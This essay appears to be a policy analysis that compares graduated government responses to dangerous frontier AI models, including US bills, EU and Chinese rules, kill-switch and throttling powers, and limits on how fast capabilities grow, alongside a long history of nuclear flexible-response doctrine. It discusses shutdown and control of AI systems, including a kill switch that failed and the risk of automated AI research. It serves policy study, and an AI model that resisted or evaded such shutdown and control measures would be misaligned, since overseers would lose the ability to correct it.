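China's rules for public AI services follow the pyramid fairly closely. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct a problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures deal largely with illegal content and do not cover research on models that the developer does not offer to the public in mainland China.

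China's 2025 national emergency plan includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for, and a national standards committee issued a guide that year on how generative AI providers should respond to incidents of differing severity. Both documents focus more on what to do after something has gone wrong than on what to do when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends matching the response to how quickly a harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. The report is Chinese-led, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as foreign institutions, and has no legal force. It prioritizes containment for harms that spread fast, while monitoring and early adjustment may be enough for those that build up slowly. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse,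 it recommends that developers set capability thresholds before deployment and keep open the options of human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback to an earlier version, and shutdown.

Reduced functionality and rollback are intermediate responses. OpenAI reduced functionality when it released Astra without its most advanced cybersecurity functions. To turn a list of such responses into a graduated trigger, a regulator would also have to specify which response applies at which threshold.

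Many governments may be unable to use such options yet. The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for each of two tasks, constraining an AI system's permissions and deployment and sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The scores rely on public information, so they could miss confidential plans.

### Three bills in the US Congress

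Congress has not passed a binding law on frontier safety. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. By early December there were three larger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

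#### FRONTIER: audits and corrections

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would divide the work between companies, private verifiers and the state. A developer's duties depend on its size over the preceding three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
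|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework and comply with it; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of these, plus assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The verification organisation would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and prescribe corrections if they were not. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but it would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to ask for corrections early, a useful step short of stopping the model that someone other than the company or the state could take.

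They would apply a rather loose standard. Under the July text, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could accept a substantial chance of disaster and still pass. The text also lets officials raise the bill's computing threshold for covered models but not lower it, which will matter as training methods improve.

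The most severe option is in the July bill, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" only as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, which leaves open how likely the disaster must be and what evidence would establish it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the recent proposals for emergency shutdowns on similar grounds, and adds that someone needs to test the shutdown procedure beforehand. The failure of OpenAI's kill switch in September is a good reason to do such testing.

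Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues report that it added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and made the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. The July version would have overridden some new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced that version, has not formally backed the revision.

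#### MONITOR: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification.

Under a law like FRONTIER, a model can reach customers if officials do nothing, but MONITOR keeps it off the market until they act. A timid regulator is therefore less of a problem at the start, because it doesn't have to use its strongest sanction to prevent a release. It may still give way later by approving every application. The approval requirement is an all-or-nothing trigger for release unless the regulator can approve a model with conditions, such as limiting access to vetted users for the first three months.

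#### SAFE: standards, evaluators and emergency orders

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan proposal of the three, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

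Testing before internal deployment matters most for a model that can automate AI research, since its developer could use it heavily without selling it. The EU's market powers would do little in that case, and an approval requirement that covers only release would come too late.

According to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also provide civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, or about July 2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. Until then, officials would have to rely mainly on emergency orders, and companies could reasonably doubt that anyone would use them for a problem of moderate size.

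### Throttling and temporary orders

Two narrower proposals include measures between a warning and a permanent ban. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Throttling a system limits how much it can do, for example by slowing its output or reducing the number of tasks it runs at once. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) highlights the power the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security to order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Developers would need to be able to throttle or suspend a model even if the government ordered only full shutdowns.

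*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would let courts halt a model for 45 days. The fixed limit makes the order easier to justify on uncertain evidence and creates a deadline for further testing. However, 45 days is too short for the nine-month laboratory trial in the earlier example of a model that might help design a pathogen, and going to court first takes time. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic has publicly called for a government power to stop dangerous models, which is more ambitious than a temporary order.

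### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hardly any company framework includes such a step. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that together these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

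The idea is part of a wider debate on "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Lifland and colleagues, who call their proposals tentative, argue that domestic limits would also slow Chinese developers, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less advanced. This would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone but not remove it, since Chinese companies also make progress of their own.

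Limits on inputs are easier to check than limits on capabilities, but they are less closely related to danger. Suppose CAISI allowed Alder to increase the computation in its largest training run by half every six months. If Alder started at 10²⁷ operations, it could use 2.25 × 10²⁷ after a year. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result during that year, the new run would be equivalent to one using 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations with the old methods. CAISI would have to tighten the limit whenever methods improved, but companies have good reason to keep those improvements secret.

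A limit on capabilities avoids that problem but requires a reliable scale for measuring them. Developers can only estimate how capable a model will be before they train it, so a company could exceed the limit by accident. The regulator would then need a further rule, such as a waiting period before the model could help build its successor. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days.

Despite these difficulties, a growth limit gives regulators an intermediate way to respond while a model is being developed. Most of the other measures here restrict release, and the emergency powers stop a model altogether. Under the SAFE draft, a regulator could let training continue at a slower pace and adjust that pace as evidence came in, an option that OpenAI's Critical clause lacks.

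### The White House accord and OpenAI's proposal

The Trump administration has relied on agreements with companies. Its executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for the government to see certain frontier models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, but by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the resulting arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

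On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. In December, the White House gave developers until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Auditors can tell the government that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but the accord creates no legal penalty for ignoring the auditors.

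Informal pressure can still be strong. The government is a large customer, and few companies would want to release a model against its wishes. In the pyramid, the administration has persuasion at the base and an uncertain threat above it. Companies may take the threat seriously because they cannot tell how far officials would go, but outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

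OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would hold the whole industry to the same series of safeguard checks, so a careful company would no longer be the only one to stop. It would require a trusted judge of the evidence, and every serious competitor would have to take part.

As reported, the proposal's only response at each threshold is to wait. Closely spaced thresholds could soften this, because a company that failed one would lose only a small next step, and the series would work much like a growth limit. If the thresholds were far apart, each failure might mean a long halt, and developers would again face heavy pressure to judge their safeguards sufficient.

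### Which steps are automatic

In the table below, a step is automatic if it follows from a stated event without a new decision by an official. The entries for the three bills describe what each bill would do if Congress passed it.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Steps short of a stop | Power to stop | Automatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; Commission's powers since August 2026 | Dialogue, document requests, evaluation, required mitigation, restricted availability, fines | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Notification by the developer at 10²⁵ operations; incident reports |
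| California's SB 53 | In force | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None | Published framework; risk summaries; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Published framework; incident reports |
| China's interim measures | In force | Warning, public criticism, order to correct | Suspension of a public service | Security assessment for some services |
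| White House order and accord | Voluntary | Government access before release; outside auditors | No published legal power | None that the law enforces |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Audits; corrections prescribed by verifiers | Commerce can block a dangerous model | Annual audit of large developers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification | Commerce can refuse approval | No release until approval |
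| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Civil penalties, human oversight, growth limits | Block on release; emergency order | Government tests before internal or external deployment |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Proposal | None reported | No progress past a threshold without safeguards | Wait at each threshold |

Most automatic steps require a developer to produce or share information, through notices, publications, tests or reports. An official then decides whether to restrict the model. This division is sensible if officials use what they learn, because a computing threshold or an incident report is too crude a basis for choosing the right restriction. But it leaves the laws open to the main objection to the pyramid, because a regulator may never act on the reports it receives.

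Approval before release avoids some of that weakness but relies heavily on the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for a federal testing gate, warned that the gate would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It suggested that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. An overloaded agency could hold back harmless models for months, or respond to complaints about the delay by approving models it had barely tested.

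## Why nuclear strategists wanted options between surrender and all-out war

Adversaries may not believe a government that can only threaten all-out war, just as companies may not believe a regulator that can only close them down. In the 1950s, critics of American nuclear policy argued that the United States should prepare smaller responses as well, so that its threats would be more believable. American and NATO doctrine came to reflect their view.

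### Massive retaliation

The policy these nuclear strategists attacked became known as massive retaliation. In a January 1954 speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the country would rely mainly on its ability to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing" (Dulles, 1954).

Dulles's main argument was about cost. If the United States met every attack where it happened and with similar forces, it would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air. Its security spending already exceeded $50 billion a year, with a projected budget deficit of $11 billion for 1954. He compared his policy to the way towns deal with burglary, where households lock their doors but rely on the threat of punishment instead of an armed guard in every home. He still wanted local defences, but thought none could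 contain the Communist armies by itself.

Dulles did not say that every attack would lead to nuclear war, and his colleagues disagreed about what he had announced. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critique from March 1954, noted that President Eisenhower denied the doctrine was new, while Dulles still maintained, though now more modestly, that it was.

Dulles cited the Korean armistice of 1953 as evidence that the approach worked. He argued that the other side had stopped fighting because it feared the war would spread beyond the limits it had chosen. That fear may have played a part, but Stalin's death four months earlier could also explain why the other side stopped.

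### The credibility objection

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, set out the main objection later in 1954 in an essay called *The Requirements of Deterrence*. He argued that a threat works only if the opponent believes that the country making it can carry it out, that the damage would be unacceptable, and that the country really would act. The opponent would judge the last point partly from past behaviour. The United States had just fought in Korea without using nuclear weapons and had stayed out of the war in Indochina, so its record gave little reason to expect it to fight a nuclear war over a similar place.

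Henry Kissinger, then an academic and later secretary of state, wrote in *Force and Diplomacy in Nuclear Age* (1956) that massive retaliation posed risks "out of proportion to the objectives to be achieved". According to *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, a summary of his 1957 book, the Soviet Union could exploit this by keeping each move too small to seem worth an all-out war. The US government would have to choose each time between suicide and a loss it could survive. An "all or nothing" policy also gave the government an incentive to wait for a clearer provocation, which might never come.

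General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, made the same case inside the government. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes his warning that if limited attacks went unchallenged, the United States would risk "the loss piecemeal of our position around the world".

Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A threat deters an opponent only if the opponent thinks it likely enough that the other side will carry it out.
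2. The opponent judges this by asking whether carrying out the threat would still make sense after deterrence had failed.
3. When each side can destroy the other's cities, an all-out war costs far more than any small loss.
4. The opponent will therefore not believe a threat of all-out war in reply to a small attack.
5. An opponent can often divide a large gain into a series of small attacks.
6. A country that can threaten only all-out war may therefore lose, in steps, something it would have fought such a war to keep. To prevent this, it needs responses whose cost is in proportion to a small attack.

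Suppose an alliance holds 150 border districts, each worth 1 unit to it, and an all-out war would do it 100 units of harm. It would fight rather than lose all 150 at once, but not to save a single district. An opponent could therefore take the districts one at a time, and no single loss would justify the war. The alliance would fight over the first district only if it were sure that the opponent would go on to take most of the others, and the opponent can always promise to stop after this one. If the alliance could defend a single district while suffering only half a unit of harm, it would have a good reason to resist at the start.

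The third premise was partly a forecast when the critics wrote. Kissinger himself thought the United States could probably still impose its will by a surprise attack until the Soviet long-range air force grew. Whether the fourth holds depends on what is at stake. In *A Strategy of Flexible Response* (1972), Army officer Peter Witteried judged that massive retaliation had been reasonably effective in Western Europe, where the high stakes made the threat more believable, and weakest where American and Soviet power did not directly meet.

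Witteried also separated deterrence, which discourages an enemy from attacking, from defence, which reduces the harm if the enemy attacks anyway. He thought the bigger flaw in massive retaliation was that it offered so little defence. Even a threat that usually works will sometimes fail, and a president who has prepared only for all-out war then has no sensible order to give. This argument for intermediate options applies even if the opponent fully believes the threat.

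Taylor had an interest in the outcome. The Army had lost almost half a million men by 1955 under Eisenhower's defence programme, and preparing for limited wars would give it more soldiers and more money. The other service chiefs largely dismissed his ideas as a pitch for the Army when he presented them in 1956. His interest is a reason to look closely at his claim that the existing forces were inadequate, though it does not make his argument wrong.

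### Flexible response under Kennedy and McNamara

In Britain, Rear Admiral Anthony Buzzard called for "graduated deterrence" in 1956. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* describes flexible response as a new name that Eisenhower's opponents gave to this strategy. Taylor, however, had already used the name in a draft paper that he brought to Washington in 1955. After retiring, he turned the paper into a book, *The Uncertain Trumpet*, which proposed five changes. The United States should:

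- protect its strategic nuclear forces so that enough would survive a Soviet attack;
- rebuild its ability to fight smaller wars, mainly with conventional weapons;
- keep a ready reserve of troops at home;
- buy the ships and aircraft to move them quickly;
- strengthen its defences against submarines.

President John F. Kennedy adopted flexible response in 1961. His administration planned to increase the Army from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16 and added options to the nuclear war plan. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* records that "flexible response" in a May 1961 policy draft meant an initial response without nuclear weapons. The White House approved and asked officials to consider raising the threshold for nuclear use further.

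Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also wanted choices within a nuclear war. In *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan, he said that if the Soviet Union launched a major attack on NATO, the main aim should be to destroy Soviet military forces, not the civilian population. The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society if necessary, which would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American cities while their own were still standing.

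This form of restraint works only if both sides practise it. According to Witteried, McNamara waited in vain for a sign that the Kremlin would adopt a similar policy. In public, he later put more emphasis on "assured destruction", the ability to absorb any attack and still retaliate at a level the enemy would find unacceptable.

In the same speech, McNamara disputed Dulles's assumption about conventional forces, saying that Soviet superiority in Europe was "by no means overwhelming" and that NATO had more men under arms than the Soviet Union and its satellites. Much of the disagreement over strategy depended on this estimate. If local defence was hopeless or ruinously expensive, as Dulles believed, preparing for limited war would waste money without giving a president a usable option. If McNamara was right, the allies could afford the forces that would make limited war a usable option.

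### NATO's three responses

NATO took another five years to agree. In December 1967, its defence ministers adopted a strategy known as MC 14/3, which NATO (1968) issued the following month. The strategy allowed three types of military response to an attack, which could be used alone or together.

**Direct defence** meant defeating the attack at the level the enemy had chosen. NATO would begin this way against anything short of a major nuclear attack. Direct defence could include nuclear weapons if political leaders authorised them, but the first objective was to counter the attack without escalating.

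If direct defence failed, NATO would turn to **deliberate escalation**. It would raise the scope or intensity of the fighting, under control where possible, until the cost and risk exceeded anything the aggressor hoped to gain. The document gives examples in rising order:

1. opening another front, or acting at sea;
2. using nuclear weapons for defence and to deny ground to the enemy;
3. a nuclear explosion as a demonstration;
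4. selective nuclear strikes on interdiction targets, such as supply routes;
5. selective nuclear strikes on other military targets.

**General nuclear response** meant massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. It was the last resort, and the planned reply to a major nuclear attack.

If Warsaw Pact troops had seized a strip of northern Norway, NATO would first have tried to retake it with local forces and reinforcements. If that failed, it might have attacked Soviet ships elsewhere, then exploded a nuclear weapon where it would do little damage, to show that worse could follow. MC 14/3 says that deliberate escalation works by weakening the enemy's will to continue, so these later steps did not have to win back the strip by themselves.

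The strategy graduated NATO's responses but set no fixed thresholds for them. It did not specify how much territory NATO would have to lose, or how many days it would have to fight, before using nuclear weapons. That would depend on the enemy's actions, the available warning and the strength of NATO's conventional forces. The vagueness was partly intended to keep an aggressor from confidently predicting NATO's specific response. It also helped the allies agree, since the US government wanted to rely more on conventional defence, while many European governments feared that this would make a long war on their territory more likely.

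MC 14/3 calls the threat of escalation the main deterrent to any attack short of a full nuclear one. But the Soviet Union could match most of NATO's steps, so it isn't obvious why the threat would deter it. Two strategists had already offered different explanations of why it would.

### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, described a ladder of 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has, as The Harvard Crimson's *On War and Violence* (1965) explained. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, separated by six thresholds that both sides would recognise.

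| Group | Rungs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Formal declarations |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | A show of force |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | A large conventional war |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear use to set an example |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | A slow exchange of attacks on nuclear forces |
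| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | A slow exchange of attacks on cities |

Writers disagree on where nuclear war begins on this ladder. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, puts the first nuclear use at rung 15 and counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after it. The New York Review of Books places the start at rung 21. Both readings have a basis in Kahn's book. He called rung 15 "barely nuclear war", a use that might be an accident or that a government might pass off as one, and placed the threshold of open nuclear use just before rung 21.

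Kahn argued that leaders could stop, bargain, match the other side or climb at each rung of the ladder, so a clash between nuclear powers would not inevitably become all-out war. He used the term "escalation dominance" to explain why climbing might frighten an opponent. If one side would be clearly better off on the next few rungs, the other has a reason to settle on the present one. For example, a country with strong conventional forces but few small nuclear weapons might win every battle and still back down from an opponent better prepared for a local nuclear war.

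On this view, a country needs forces suited to many rungs of the ladder, which can become very expensive. It also needs to know which rung it is on and to expect the opponent to see the situation in much the same way. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises, not a rigid template for them. The ladder provides no evidence that leaders under attack would move through the rungs in order, and no war between nuclear powers has reached its upper half.

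### Schelling and the threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different explanation that doesn't require an advantage on the next rung. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a limited step can frighten an opponent because it raises the risk of a general war that neither side has chosen. Leaders who would never order such a war might still end up in one through a false alarm, a panicked officer or a misreading of the enemy's intentions. This threat is easier to believe than massive retaliation because it doesn't depend on anyone deliberately starting a war that would destroy their own country.

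Schelling illustrated the idea with a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat is hard to believe if the driver only says it, but if he accelerates, the risk of a crash rises, and the hitchhiker can end it by giving up the gun. Schelling then imagined a car that was perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty. The driver could not use that car to threaten anyone, because he would have no reason to reach sixty and the hitchhiker would know it. To make a believable threat, he needs speeds at which a fatal crash is possible but not certain.

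Schelling also showed how large the risk should be. Suppose the opponent gains 1 by taking something and loses X if war follows, while the defender gains 1 by keeping it and loses Y in a war. Let π be the probability that defiance leads to war. The threat deters the opponent if

π > 1 / (1 + X).

The threat may also go off by accident when the opponent has complied, as a watchdog may bite an innocent visitor. If the chance of such an accident is π multiplied by some number a, the defender should make the threat only if

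π < 1 / (a(1 + Y)).

In the border district example, each district is worth 1, so X and Y might both be 99. If a is one quarter, the useful range for π is between 1% and 4%. Even if the opponent fully believed a threat of certain war, it would deter no better than a 2% risk, and it would create a 25% chance of accidental war. If a were 1, there would be no useful range, and the defender would do better to make no threat. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real crisis, but the formula shows why a smaller threat can be better than a larger one for reasons other than credibility.

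American troops in Europe had often been described as a trip wire that would set off general war if Soviet forces crossed it. Schelling proposed a "graduated series of trip wires", each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of war rose as the enemy advanced. This left room for mistakes. If the United States threatened certain war and the Soviet Union could not stop its allies in time, the United States would have to start the war or expose its threat as a bluff. If the threat was instead a one-in-twenty risk of war, both sides would probably avoid war, and the Soviet Union could still reduce the risk by withdrawing.

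Critics of massive retaliation had predicted a series of small Soviet advances, and some were puzzled that there had not been more in the 1950s. Drawing on his theory, Schelling suggested that Soviet leaders may have feared setting off a war by accident, even if they doubted that the United States would start one on purpose. Other explanations are possible, including that the Soviet Union did not want to advance.

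The two theories imply different conduct. For Kahn, clear limits are valuable because leaders can regain control in the gaps between rungs. Schelling warned that making a threat too safe could weaken it, because a limited war that everyone was certain would stay limited would lose much of its power to deter. He also thought the losing side might deliberately make the situation less controllable. Kahn took this into account, since he thought the upper rungs influenced behaviour far below them. MC 14/3 drew on both ideas. Under it, NATO was to control escalation where possible while leaving the enemy unsure where it would end.

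### Limited options from 1974 to the present

The same concern returned when the Soviet Union caught up in long-range nuclear weapons. In 1970, President Nixon asked whether a president facing a nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that Americans would die in return. Sandia National Laboratories' *US Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2001), an official history, labels the doctrine of 1969 to 1977 "Flexible Strategic Options" and that of 1977 to 1981 "Countervailing."

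Nixon responded in January 1974 by signing National Security Decision Memorandum 242, usually known as the Schlesinger doctrine after his defence secretary, James Schlesinger. In it, he directed planners to develop limited nuclear options that would protect vital interests and show the enemy both determination and restraint. If deterrence failed, the United States would try to end the war early, on acceptable terms and at the lowest feasible level of conflict. McNamara's 1962 plan still involved a very large attack on military targets, whereas some of Schlesinger's options might use only a few weapons.

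President Carter's Presidential Directive 59, from July 1980, set out what his defence secretary, Harold Brown, called a countervailing strategy. The United States had to convince Soviet leaders that they could not achieve anything they would regard as victory at any level of war, but it did not have to be able to win a nuclear war itself. The directive called for plans to strike what American officials thought those leaders valued most, including their military forces and their means of political control. Brown doubted that a nuclear exchange would stay limited, but he wanted limited options because Soviet leaders might be less doubtful and because a president might need an alternative to surrender or all-out war if deterrence failed.

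By the time of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, the supposed gap was much narrower. The United States already had low-yield bombs that aircraft could drop. The review argued that Russia might still expect to gain from a small nuclear strike if it believed that American aircraft could not get through its defences and that a president would hesitate to reply with a much larger warhead. It proposed putting a low-yield warhead on some submarine-launched missiles, which are fast and hard to intercept, and developing a new nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines. The Navy had deployed the warhead, the W76-2, by early 2020. Outside analysts estimate its yield at less than 10 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the standard version.

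The review claimed that such options would raise the threshold for nuclear use, while critics expected them to lower it. The review's reasoning is close to Kissinger's, with a small nuclear attack in place of a small conventional one. It also depends on a belief about what Russian leaders expect, which is hard to know from outside. If they never doubted that the United States would answer a small strike, the new warhead addressed a problem that existed mainly in American planning.

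The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the W76-2 to deter limited nuclear use but cancelled the cruise missile, judging that existing and planned weapons made it unnecessary. Congress continued to fund the missile. In 2023, a bipartisan commission that Congress set up to study nuclear posture recommended a wider range of nuclear options for regional wars, this time with both Russia and China in mind.

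## The objection that limited nuclear options make escalation easier

Many critics of limited nuclear options accept that a threat of all-out war is hard to believe, but they doubt that smaller options solve the problem. Some expect leaders to use small weapons more readily, while others think a limited nuclear war would not stay limited. European critics in the 1960s feared that preparing smaller responses would show that the United States would never resort to all-out war. A later argument is that leaders who make a threat believable may become obliged to carry it out. These objections rest on different premises, and some of them conflict.

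### Whether small weapons are easier to use

The simplest objection is that leaders who would never destroy a city might use a weapon they expect to kill few civilians, and that any nuclear use, however small, makes further use more likely. If both are true, adding small weapons to an arsenal makes all-out war more likely.

John Gower, a retired British rear admiral who worked on UK nuclear policy, makes this case against the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review in *The Dangerous Illogic of Twenty-First-Century Deterrence Through Planning for Nuclear Warfighting* (2018). He argues that low-yield weapons create a "safe space" in which leaders can imagine using them at a tolerable risk to their own country. The danger is greatest when the fighting is on someone else's territory, as it would be in a European war between Russia and the United States.

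He also draws on his own experience in the Royal Navy. Soon after joining in 1978, he trained on frigates that carried nuclear depth bombs, and slept within feet of where they were stored. The crews tacitly accepted that they would use these weapons in any Atlantic battle with the Soviet Northern Fleet. One officer's memory is weak evidence of how a president would behave, but it suggests that handling nuclear weapons routinely can make them seem less exceptional.

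According to the review, these weapons would raise the threshold for nuclear use by discouraging Russia from a small strike. Gower is mainly concerned with how willing the weapons' owner is to use nuclear weapons, and the review with how willing its opponent is. Both could be right, since the same warhead might make an American president more willing to use a nuclear weapon and a Russian president less willing.

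Even if nuclear use became more common, all-out war might not. Suppose when both sides have only large weapons, one of them uses a nuclear weapon in 2 of every 100 serious crises, and half of those cases end in all-out war. The risk of all-out war is then 1 in 100. Now suppose small weapons raise nuclear use to 5 crises in 100. The risk of all-out war falls to 0.5 in 100 if a tenth of those cases grow into all-out war, but rises to 2 in 100 if two fifths do. Much of the disagreement about small weapons is therefore about whether anyone could stop a nuclear war once it had begun.

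### Whether a limited war can stay limited

Leaders on both sides could stop a nuclear war partway only if they knew what had been hit, could reach their own forces, understood what the other side wanted, and preferred stopping to going on. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball concentrated on the physical requirements in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). Command posts, radars and communication links were fewer and more fragile than the weapons they served. Ball expected control to become very difficult after some tens of nuclear explosions, even if neither side aimed at the other's command system. He later examined the same problem for a war confined to one region in *Controlling Theatre Nuclear War* (Ball, 1989).

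Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, focused more on the reasoning behind limited options. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that planners were treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones, as though an advantage at one level of fighting would settle the outcome. But neither side could protect its cities, even if it was ahead at that level. Leaders under attack might also fail to recognize that a strike was meant to signal restraint.

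The low-yield W76-2 warhead sits on the same type of submarine-launched missile as much larger warheads, so a government that detects a launch cannot tell which kind is coming. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, call this a "discrimination problem" and report fears that it would lead leaders to respond too early or too strongly. Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement*, makes a related argument about American, Chinese and Russian command systems. A government that spied on another's networks or struck its early-warning systems might unintentionally convince it that a nuclear attack was coming.

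Gower adds that if good communication and mutual understanding had not prevented the first nuclear use, leaders would have to rebuild them afterwards, while dealing with damaged electronics, contradictory reports and a frightened public.

Defenders of limited options reply that each further strike requires somebody's decision, and that the person deciding has every reason to be afraid. According to H-Diplo's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that leaders can still choose even though chance plays a role in nuclear crises, so much depends on who those leaders are and on their state of mind. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) complained that journalists, academics and officials often listed reasons a war might turn nuclear and left out the reasons for caution, partly because a confident alarmist is easier to quote.

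Another reply concedes most of the objection. A president already under nuclear attack would be better off with a one-in-five chance of ending the war early than with no chance. Harold Brown supported limited options partly for this reason. The argument is strong once deterrence has failed, but it is a weaker reason to build such weapons in peacetime, since having them may affect whether deterrence fails.

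The Cold War ended before anyone settled whether limited nuclear options make escalation easier. Cimbala (2012), in *On Nuclear War*, recalls that serious studies in the 1980s examined how a nuclear war might end, but that keeping one under political control got little attention in a debate split between people who saw the weapons purely as a deterrent and people who planned to use them.

### European doubts about the final step

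Charles de Gaulle, France's president from 1959 to 1969, doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. French strategists such as Pierre Gallois argued that no country would accept its own destruction to save an ally, and they saw flexible response as confirmation of this.

Their objection assumes that other governments judge intentions by preparations, and that a country that meant to answer an invasion with all-out war would be unlikely to spend so much on ways to avoid it. If Soviet leaders reasoned like this, they might risk a limited war, which would be fought in Europe and leave Soviet and American territory intact. Carte Blanche, a NATO air exercise in 1955, had given West Germans some idea of the possible damage. Planners simulated more than 300 nuclear explosions, most of them on German soil, and estimated that 1.7 million Germans would die.

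France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, a year before the remaining members adopted flexible response, and relied on its own threat to destroy Soviet cities.

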